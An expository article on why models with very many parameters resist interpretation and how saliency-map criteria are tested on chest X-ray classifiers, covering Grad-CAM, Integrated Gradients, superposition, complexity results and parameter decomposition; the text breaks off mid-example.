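# Interpretability criteria for models with very large parameter counts, and how to test them on medical image classifiers

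## Parameters, convolutional classifiers and interpretable measures

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A formula that estimates cancer risk from a patient's age, smoking and family history is easy to interpret because it has one weight for each factor, and a doctor can read the weights and judge whether they make medical sense. Reyes, Meier and colleagues (2020) give this example in *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* and contrast it with a neural network that diagnoses disease from lung images. They would not call the network interpretable, because its neurons interact in too many ways for a person to follow unaided.

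A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Training on examples sets the constants in these calculations, called parameters. Even a small image classifier has millions of them, and the largest language models have more than a trillion. Nobody can read that many numbers, so researchers compute a shorter summary, such as a heat map laid over the image. A heat map can misrepresent the network, so researchers also need criteria for a good heat map and tests that can show when one fails them. They have run many of these tests on medical image classifiers, mostly those for chest X-rays.

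### What a parameter is

A parameter is a number in a model that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights, and others are biases. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. This function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

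Training begins with random parameter values. The training program feeds in labelled images, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and works out for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times. No person chooses the final values, and the individual parameters have no names.

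### From an image to a score

A convolutional classifier slides small learned filters over an image and outputs a score for each class, such as "pneumonia". Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained such classifiers on chest X-rays resized to 224 by 224 greyscale pixels. Each image was a grid of 50,176 brightness values.

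A 3×3 filter on such an image is a grid of nine weights. At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by these weights, adds the products and a bias, and applies ReLU. Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, and the bias is 0. The products cancel over an evenly grey patch, so the result is 0. The result is 3 where dark pixels (value 0) on the left meet bright pixels (value 1) on the right. This filter responds to one kind of vertical edge, such as the line where dark lung borders the bright heart. Its results from all positions form a new grid, called a channel or feature map.

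Each filter in a convolutional layer covers all the input channels and produces one output channel. In a layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels, each 3×3 filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The 64 filters therefore have 36,864 weights, plus 64 biases, one per filter. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has layers of this shape but omits the biases because a normalisation step after each convolution supplies the shift. The number of weights does not depend on the size of the image, since each filter uses the same weights at every position. With 56×56 channels, a layer that had a separate weight for each pair of input and output values would need about 40 billion weights.

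The grids get smaller and the channels more numerous deeper in the network. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 values. The network averages the values in each channel, multiplies each average by its own weight, and adds the products and a bias. The sum is the raw score for the class, and a final function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A classifier that reports several findings has a separate set of final weights for each.

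### How many parameters, and how long to read them

Cedro and Chlebus count 6.9 million parameters in DenseNet-121, a common choice for chest X-rays, and 23.5 million in ResNet-50. The standard versions, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes, have about 8 million and 25.6 million because their last layer is bigger. The largest network in their comparison has 302.8 million parameters. It is ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, which processes images mostly without sliding filters.

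Language models are far larger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral published a model with one trillion parameters in October 2026. A week later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Most companies that keep their weights private do not publish parameter counts.

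A person who inspected one parameter every second, without sleep or breaks, would need the following times.

| Model | Parameters | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| One 3×3 layer, 64 channels in and out | 36,928 | 10 hours |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 million | 80 days |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 272 days |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 million | 9.6 years |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 31,700 years |
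| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 88,700 years |

The last row overstates the computation behind any single output. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each piece of input to a few of its many sub-networks. It uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, according to TechNode, and reading those would still take about 3,300 years. The choice of sub-networks also changes with the input. The earlier Kimi K3, which has the same total parameter count, uses 16 of its 896 sub-networks at a time, according to Kimi's launch announcement.

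Reyes and colleagues grant that a person could comprehend every computation in a deep network in theory, though not in practice. But someone who spent 272 days on ResNet-50 would still have only a list of 23.5 million numbers, with no explanation of what raises the pneumonia score. A weight of 0.03 in the thirtieth layer matters only through the channels it connects, and these need not represent anything a doctor would recognise, since a network can represent more features than it has neurons (superposition). Reyes and colleagues also point out that even a linear model becomes hard to understand once it has thousands of parameters.

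### Measures, and the criteria for judging them

An interpretable measure is a quantity or map that researchers compute from a model to tell a person how the model works or why it gave an output. Reyes and colleagues call an explanation of one output local and an account of the whole model global. A local explanation concerns one patient, such as what in an X-ray raised the score. A global account would have to hold for every image that a hospital might feed into the model. Reyes and colleagues recommend global methods during development, when a team wants to compare what the network has learned with medical knowledge and to look for biases in the training data. A collection of local explanations is not enough for a global account, because even a hundred heat maps centred on the lungs do not show what the classifier will do with the next image.

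The most common local measure in radiology is the saliency map, which shows how important each pixel or region is to the classifier's output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, describes a global measure that gives a single number, called testing with concept activation vectors. Researchers collect images that show a concept, such as lung nodules with spiky margins, and a control set. They find the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets, then report the fraction of cases in which more of the concept would raise the score for a given class.

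A criterion is a condition that an interpretable measure must meet, stated so that a test can show whether the measure fails. For example, "the map must change when random numbers replace the trained parameters" is a criterion because anyone with the network can test it, while "the map should be helpful" is too vague to test. Researchers have proposed several lists of criteria, but according to the 2026 review, the field still lacks a standard way to evaluate explanations.

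Localisation and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Localisation is the overlap between a saliency map and a region that an expert has marked. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. For example, a classifier for collapsed lung might learn to detect the drainage tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. An accurate map of this classifier highlights the tube, so it is faithful but scores badly on localisation. A map that highlights the collapsed area scores well on localisation but misleads the doctor about what the classifier detects. The second case is more worrying, according to the review, because nobody can distinguish that map from a faithful one by looking at it.

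### How the main saliency methods compute their maps

**Input gradient.** The oldest of these methods reuses the machinery of training. In training, the program works backwards through the network to find how the error changes with each parameter. The same backward pass can continue to the image and find how the score changes with each pixel. If S(x) is the score of the chosen class for image x, the map gives pixel i the value

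Mᵢ = |∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

that is, the size of the change in the score per unit of change in that pixel's brightness. One forward pass and one backward pass yield the values for all 50,176 pixels. The derivative describes only very small changes, though. It measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which need not be how much the pixel contributed.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show that the plain gradient can miss the cause of a change in output. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and only x can have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero. The plain gradient therefore fails the paper's Sensitivity criterion, which requires that if an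 input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score.

**Integrated Gradients.** Their own method avoids the flat region by adding up gradients along the way. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real image x. The value for pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

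where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In practice a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. In the one-input example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. This is exactly the change in the output. The match is general: the values of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

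When the baseline is black, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any black pixel, regardless of how the network uses that pixel. Air is dark on a chest X-ray, and a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area of escaped air, so a black baseline understates the importance of that area.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they found that experiments could not separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. If a map highlights the wrong place, either the method or the classifier may be at fault. But axioms do not always determine which method is better. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics gives half to each input. Both sets of scores add up to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede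 that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

**Grad-CAM.** Gradient-weighted class activation mapping stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Write Aₖ(u, v) for the value of channel k at grid position (u, v), and Z for the number of positions. The method first gives each channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over that channel:

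wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵤᵥ ∂S/∂Aₖ(u, v)

It then adds up the channels with these weights and removes negative values:

L(u, v) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v) )

If two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their values are 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A position where their values are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0. The program then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image.

The stretching explains why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. In ResNet-50, each of the 49 grid cells covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. In the collapsed-lung images that Cedro and Chlebus used, the average marked area is 709 pixels, less than one cell. Removing negative values is also questionable, because it discards information from regions that count against a diagnosis. Reyes and colleagues cite experiments by Ancona and colleagues in which covering up negative evidence raised the output.

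The tests on medical images repeatedly use three more methods. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their input gradients, which reduces speckle in the resulting map. Guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU only where both the forward value and the gradient are positive. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by the Integrated Gradients values inside them.

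### Why medical images

A medical image classifier can score well in testing for reasons that will not hold in use, and its errors harm patients. The 2026 review lists the drainage tube among the shortcuts that chest X-ray models have used, along with signs that an image came from a portable scanner or a particular institution. A classifier that depends on the tube will do worst with untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A faithful explanation could reveal this problem, but accuracy measured on images from the same hospital will not.

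Experts can also mark where the disease is on a medical image, which gives a reference to compare an explanation against. Cedro and Chlebus used a COVID-19 collection with 3,812 marked regions for 4,369 images, and a collapsed-lung collection with 2,669 for 12,047. The regions cover 18.1 per cent of the image on average in the COVID-19 set and 1.4 per cent in the other. An explanation that spread importance evenly across the image would therefore place about 18 per cent of it inside the marked region in the first set and about 1 per cent in the second. Any localisation score should be compared with this chance baseline, the score an uninformative explanation would get on the same test.

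The classifiers are also small enough to train repeatedly, which some criteria require. Cedro and Chlebus trained eleven models on three sets of images and repeated each experiment with three random starting points. Few groups could do that with a trillion-parameter model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 120,000 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so a measure that passed every test on the classifier would still need testing on the language model.

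## Theoretical arguments: why many parameters resist interpretation

Researchers give four main reasons why a network with many parameters is hard to interpret. People cannot follow so many computational steps, a single weight has no fixed meaning, one unit can carry several features, and some questions about a network take a computer too long to answer. Two of these problems appear even in networks with fewer than twenty parameters, so the parameter count cannot be the whole explanation.

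### What a person can follow

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A risk formula with five factors meets both criteria.

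A linear classifier for chest X-rays would fail both criteria, even though a weighted sum is one of the simplest models. It would have one weight for each of 50,176 pixels, so at one multiplication per second, a person would need 14 hours per patient. The inputs would have no intuitive explanation either, because the pixel in row 100, column 80 may show rib in one patient and lung in the next. Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, because a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

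Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity may span only several orders of magnitude. A month is about 40,000 times as long as a minute, yet no reader could work through a large language model in either.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much computation one prediction takes. A decision tree with 20 full levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,048,575 questions, but each prediction uses only 20 of them, which a person could trace in a few minutes. Convolutional classifiers instead use each weight many times. A 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels applies each of its 36,864 weights at every position of a 56-by-56 grid, so it performs about 116 million multiplications per image.

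Decomposability can fail even in a model with two inputs, because a reader may misinterpret one weight without knowing what the other input is. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of flu vaccination, whose weight in a linear model may be positive or negative depending on which other inputs are included. Suppose that 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, 30 per cent of the vaccinated and 35 per cent of the unvaccinated catch flu, compared with 5 and 10 per cent among the young. Overall, 25 per cent of the vaccinated catch flu, against 15 per cent of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model without age as an input therefore gives vaccination a weight of +0.10. Adding age changes the weight to −0.05, which matches the 5-point reduction within each age group.

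### One function, many sets of weights

For a fixed set of inputs, none of which duplicates the others, a linear model has exactly one set of weights for each function it can compute. In a neural network, several sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, one small network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), the second computes ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂), and the output is three times the first minus twice the second. The table shows this network and two altered versions, each with the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.

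| Version | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 4 | ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) = 1 | 3×4 − 2×1 = 10 |
| Units swapped | ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) = 1 | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 4 | −2×1 + 3×4 = 10 |
| First unit scaled by 10 | ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂ + 10) = 40 | ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) = 1 | 0.3×40 − 2×1 = 10 |

The three versions give the same output for every input. Swapping the units only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying everything that enters a unit by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c also leaves the output unchanged. The weight from x₁ to the first unit is 2, −1 or 20 depending on the version, so its position, sign and size cannot be interpreted on their own.

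A layer's 64 channels can be arranged in 64! orders, or about 10⁸⁹, without changing the network's function, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. ResNet-50 has six 64-channel layers that can be reordered independently, which gives more than 10⁵³⁴ equivalent versions from those layers alone. Scaling adds infinitely many more, because the scaling factor can be any positive number. If two hospitals train the same architecture on the same images from different random starting points, they have no reason to expect similar weights at the same positions in their two model files.

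This argument rules out interpreting single weights or ranking them by raw size, but not every calculation that uses weights. In the original network, the path from x₁ through the first unit has weights 2 and 3, whose product is 6. In the scaled version, the weights are 20 and 0.3, and the product is still 6. The input gradient is also unchanged. At this input, a small increase in x₁ raises the output by 8 times that increase in all three versions.

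Whether parameters can be interpreted depends less on how many there are than on how they combine. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that the constant G in Newton's law of gravity has a clear meaning, the strength of gravity, because every gravitational force is proportional to it. Replacing G with the product of two constants, a and b, would add only one parameter, but neither constant would have a meaning of its own, because doubling a and halving b would change no prediction.

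### More features than units

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. If each unit stood for one thing, a reader could label the units and work with the labels, ignoring the units' order and scale.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use a small model of superposition that comes from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. It has five input features but only two hidden units, and it must squeeze the five numbers into two and then reconstruct them. When few features are present at a time, training can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two units, and the five directions form a regular pentagon. If every arrow has length 1, the features add these amounts to the two units:

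| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Suppose only A is present, so the hidden values are 1.00 and 0.00. To reconstruct a feature, the model multiplies the two hidden values by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the products. This gives 1.00 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for A and zero for the others. The model has identified the right feature out of five with only two units. Slightly longer arrows would raise the 0.69 to 1.

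The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If A and C are both present, the hidden values are 0.19 and 0.59. The reconstruction gives 0.19 for A, 0.19 for C and 0.62 for B. After the bias and ReLU, only B is left, even though B is absent and A and C are present. Superposition therefore suits features that are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

Unit 1 responds to all five features and unit 2 to four of them. Collecting the inputs that raise unit 1 would turn up A, B and E, which may have nothing in common. Any weight on unit 1 affects all five features. Saliency maps can have the same problem. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so if one channel responds to both drainage tubes and rib edges, a map that uses this channel because of the tube will also highlight the ribs.

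Larger layers have much more room for superposition. The 2,048 channels at the end of ResNet-50 allow at most 2,048 exactly perpendicular directions. But two random directions in that space are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02, so many more features could fit with little interference.

Even so, superposition comes from having too few units for the features, not from having many parameters. The pentagon model represents five features with two hidden units, using ten weights and five biases. Adding three hidden units and fifteen weights could give each feature its own unit, which would make the larger model easier to interpret. In practice, size helps only if the number of features worth storing does not grow with the network.

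### Questions that take too long to answer

A person who cannot understand a network by inspecting it might use a computer to answer precise questions about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for different kinds of model whose input values and outputs are all 0 or 1. One question is whether a set of input values is a sufficient reason for an output. Given a model M, an input x and a set S of positions in x, the computer must answer yes if M(z) = M(x) for every input z that agrees with x on all the positions in S, and no otherwise. For an X-ray with only black and white pixels, this could mean asking whether the pixels inside the lungs determine the model's diagnosis regardless of the rest of the image.

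The question is easy to answer for a linear model. Suppose that the model outputs 1 when 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is at least 1, and that x₁ = 1 is the proposed reason for an output of 1. The computer sets every other input to its least favourable value: x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 0. The sum is then 3 − 2 = 1, which still reaches the threshold, so x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee an output of 1. Because each input moves the sum in a fixed direction, the computer can check a proposed reason in one pass through the weights.

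In a network with hidden units, the least favourable value of one input can depend on the others. This makes the network flexible enough to encode a logic puzzle, in which a solution must make every clause true. For the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", with true coded as 1 and false as 0, the hidden unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit per clause, the network can output 1 exactly when no clause fails. If the network outputs 1 for an arbitrary assignment of true and false, that assignment solves the puzzle. If it outputs 0, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when every other assignment also gives 0, which means the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons would therefore also give a fast method for solving all such puzzles.

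Barceló and colleagues obtained the following results for four questions. "Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which is the usual standard for a practical algorithm.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs settle the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
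| Do some k or fewer inputs settle the output? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other inputs give output 1? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for the problems with labels other than "polynomial". NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, and coNP-complete problems are their counterparts for "no" answers. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that seem harder still.

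No question in the table is easier to answer for the neural network than for either of the other two models. Linear models and decision trees can't be ranked against each other from the table, because each has a polynomial-time algorithm for a question that is hard for the other. How interpretable a model is, in this sense, therefore depends on which question someone asks about it.

In the first three rows, the gaps between polynomial and harder entries exist only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. If P = NP, those three questions have polynomial algorithms for every kind of model. The gap in the counting row also follows from P ≠ NP, but exact counting might stay hard even if P = NP. The gap between decision trees and networks in the third row needs the stronger assumption NP ≠ coNP. None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT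 needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026). Claims that relied on the hypothesis to show that an explanation query must take exponential time have therefore lost their support, though the queries could still need far more than polynomial time.

These theorems have limited practical use because they describe the worst network of each size, and a trained X-ray classifier may be much easier to analyze. The sufficient-reason question also covers every possible filling of the remaining pixels, including noise that no scanner would produce, while a radiologist would care only about realistic images. A computer can try random fillings and may quickly find one that changes the diagnosis, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. This uncertainty weakens random testing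 as a safety check, and it grows with the number of inputs as well as the number of parameters.

### A network with 39 parameters

If parameter count were the main obstacle, a very small network should be easy to understand. Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023), in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, tested this on about the simplest convolutional network possible. Its input is a row of 32 brightness values showing a uniform band centred on a uniform background, and it must estimate the band's radius (half its width). The network applies one five-weight filter with a bias, then ReLU, then a weighted sum over the 32 positions with another bias, for a total of 39 parameters.

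They trained one version on bright bands only and another on both bright and dark bands. The filters looked like edge detectors, but they could not at first tell what the final weights were doing. The second version also failed at the task, and noise could not explain why. Without noise, its typical error was still 1.5 pixels, compared with 1.7 with noise, while the first version's error fell from 1.1 to 0.5.

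Dagès and colleagues then derived the required weights by hand. The filter produces a peak at the left edge of a bright band and a dip at the right edge, both proportional to the contrast between band and background. If each is half the contrast, a contrast of 0.8 gives +0.4 and −0.4, and a contrast of 0.2, the smallest in the data, gives +0.1 and −0.1. A bias of 0.05 raises the whole signal, and ReLU then cuts the dip to zero, so the right edge shows a drop from 0.05 to 0 whatever the contrast. The left peak still varies with the contrast, so the final weights must be zero on the left half to remove its effect. On the right half they must decrease linearly, so that the position of the drop determines the output. The trained weights closely resembled this design but did not match it exactly, because the derivation assumes clean signals and very fine resolution.

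The same analysis explains the failure. With a dark band, the constant drop moves to the left half, where the final weights are zero, and the variable peak moves to the right half, where they are nonzero. Under mild assumptions, no values of the 39 parameters handle both cases. Dagès and colleagues designed a network with a second convolutional layer that handles both. In this case, a larger network would have been more accurate and just as well understood, because the researchers knew the purpose of each step.

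Their study is evidence that a network with few parameters can still be hard to understand, since explaining 39 numbers took a mathematical derivation, even on a problem where the right answer is known exactly. It is also some evidence that larger networks are harder to understand, because they explained every weight in the one-dimensional case but report that networks with several filters were much harder to analyse. They consider it unreasonable to expect anyone to explain every weight of a complex network in a real application.

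### Short descriptions of large models

A model with a huge number of parameters can still have a short description. A layer with 50,176 weights that all equal 1/50,176 computes the average brightness of an X-ray. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a million weights and copies its input.

Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to description length, the length of the shortest program that would produce the model. They also take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size. These ideas are consistent only if larger models need longer descriptions. That is usually true of trained networks, but the copying matrix is an exception, and Gambhir and colleagues allow that special parameter values can make a model simpler than its form suggests.

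A short description is not enough for understanding. A pseudo-random number generator can be a few lines of code, yet nobody can predict its output without running it. Gambhir and colleagues use this as an analogy for deep networks, whose code anyone with access could inspect in principle. For a person, a good description must be short and made of parts whose effects are easy to predict.

Braun and colleagues turned description length into a quantity that a computer can minimise. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights of a trained network as one long list and splits it into components, each a full list of the same length. The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Braun and colleagues call the first condition faithfulness, but the term has a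 different meaning for saliency maps, where it concerns what the output depends on.

They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output. A matrix of rank two does this for two independent pairs of directions, and so on. For an input x, the ideal description length is

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank)

where the sum runs over the components that the network needs for x, C is the total number of components, rank is the component's total rank over all layers, and α is the number of bits that the researchers allow for each unit of rank. The term log₂ C is the number of bits needed to say which component it is.

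With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. If α is 8, a rank-one component takes 10 + 8 = 18 bits each time the network uses it. When the network uses two such components together, they take 36 bits, while a merged component of rank two takes 10 + 2×8 = 26. When it uses only one of them, the separate component takes 18 bits and the merged one still takes 26. Merging saves bits on average if the two occur together on more than about 44 per cent of the inputs that use either. A larger α favours smaller components, so the researchers' choice of α determines how finely the method divides the network.

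Gradient descent cannot minimise this formula directly, because ranks and component counts change in jumps. The method instead uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for a given input, keeps only the most important components, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It also replaces rank with a smooth penalty.

#### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose correct decomposition they believed they knew. In the pentagon model, it found five components, one per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine of 0.998 with the true ones) but were about 11 per cent too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not have found all five because it gives at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

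The second network had to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), with only 50 hidden units. Training spread each function over several units, which made the units polysemantic. Giving each unit one function would have solved only half the task. The method still recovered a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then switched off half the components at random. The error rose little when they spared the components responsible for the current input, but a lot when they did not. However, some components also contained part of a second function, and the results were even less clean when the 50 units were spread over two layers.

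These tests show that a network with polysemantic units can still be described, at least at this scale. The method was impractical for larger networks, though, because it often found the right answer only after extensive tuning, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

#### What later work changed

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the memory cost by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of rank one. A small learned function predicts how important each piece is for an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the program multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and the output should stay the same. The method avoids the gradient estimates and the need to fix in advance how many components to keep.

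On the pentagon model, the second method's pieces had the right direction and were within 1 per cent of the right length. In the network with 100 functions, it contradicted the first method, which had split the output matrix into about 100 components. The second method found 50 pieces that all worked together as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier answer to a badly chosen setting, but they had not been sure beforehand which answer was right. A toy network is useful for checking a decomposition only if somebody knows the correct one independently, and here the main evidence came from another version of the same approach.

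Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises, also looks for directions in weight space that the model uses for few inputs. However, its components must reproduce the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

The largest test so far is on a language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding tables. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's 24 weight matrices into pieces with a stricter method called adversarial parameter decomposition. Earlier versions could miss pieces that cancel out. For example, if one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing only one changes the output, but removing both does not. The new method searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the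 model's output most, and trains the decomposition so that removing them has little effect.

The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that would explain nothing about the network. Someone could create a separate component for each training example, made to give the right output for that example alone, and add one last component to make the total match the original weights. Each input would then need only one component. This decomposition fails the stricter test because its components interfere with one another when several are active.

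The method found 9,972 active pieces in the language model, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many of them responded to recognisable kinds of text, and Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing one piece by hand. But a model that kept only the pieces marked as important performed no better than the original had after 12 per cent of its training. The worst-case search also still found combinations of pieces marked as unimportant that can ruin the output. The difference between the original and altered predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think that complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough enough search can exploit harmless noise, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

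The description is also long in absolute terms. Each piece has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix it comes from, so the 205 pieces in use at one position contain between about 315,000 and 787,000 numbers. The full set of active pieces contains at least 15 million numbers, the same order of magnitude as the 28 million weights they came from. There is still a gain, because a reader needs only about 2 per cent of the pieces at a time and can label a piece with its role instead of reading its numbers. Most of that gain is lost if the labels are wrong or vague.

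Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they lack a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. Their objective shortens the description of the weights in use, which they regard as only a proxy for the short description of the computation that a person wants. That description would include what happens when pieces interact inside a ReLU or a similar function.

They list vision models among the domains to try next. ResNet-50 is smaller than the language model they decomposed, so size alone should not prevent trying the method on a chest X-ray classifier.

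## Conceptual proposals: what an interpretable measure should satisfy

If someone split a chest X-ray classifier into a few thousand labelled pieces, a hospital would still need to know whether the labels were right and whether they helped anyone. Researchers have proposed several sets of criteria for judging this. Some apply to the model, some to the explanation, and some to the user's performance.

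### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that most researchers relied on a "you'll know it when you see it" notion of interpretability, and they proposed three levels of evaluation.

At the application-grounded level, real users do the real task. Radiologists might diagnose one set of X-rays with saliency maps and a similar set without them. The maps fail if radiologists make as many errors with them as without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people. Maps that help a little still have room to improve if a colleague's notes help much more.

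The human-grounded level uses simpler tasks, often with lay participants. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, even if it is wrong. For example, if the classifier reports pneumonia in a healthy lung, the correct answer is "pneumonia". In counterfactual simulation, they must work out what change to the input would produce a different output. The third task, choosing the better of two explanations, is the weakest test because people may prefer a tidy explanation to an accurate one.

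Evaluation at the functionally-grounded level uses no human participants. Researchers instead measure a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. This costs less than experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once such experiments have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is immature or when human experiments would be unethical.

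To find good proxies, they suggest a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and users' performance in each cell. Patterns in the table could show which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. For example, they expect the time available to matter, because a doctor at the bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. The same explanation could therefore suit the scientist but not the doctor. Filling the table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs its own experiment.

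### Axioms for attribution scores

The axioms behind Integrated Gradients are functionally grounded criteria that can be checked by proof. Besides sensitivity and completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means a method must give the same scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every input. They think an explanation should not depend on which of several equivalent parameter sets training reaches.

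Their paper includes two small networks that show how a method can fail:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

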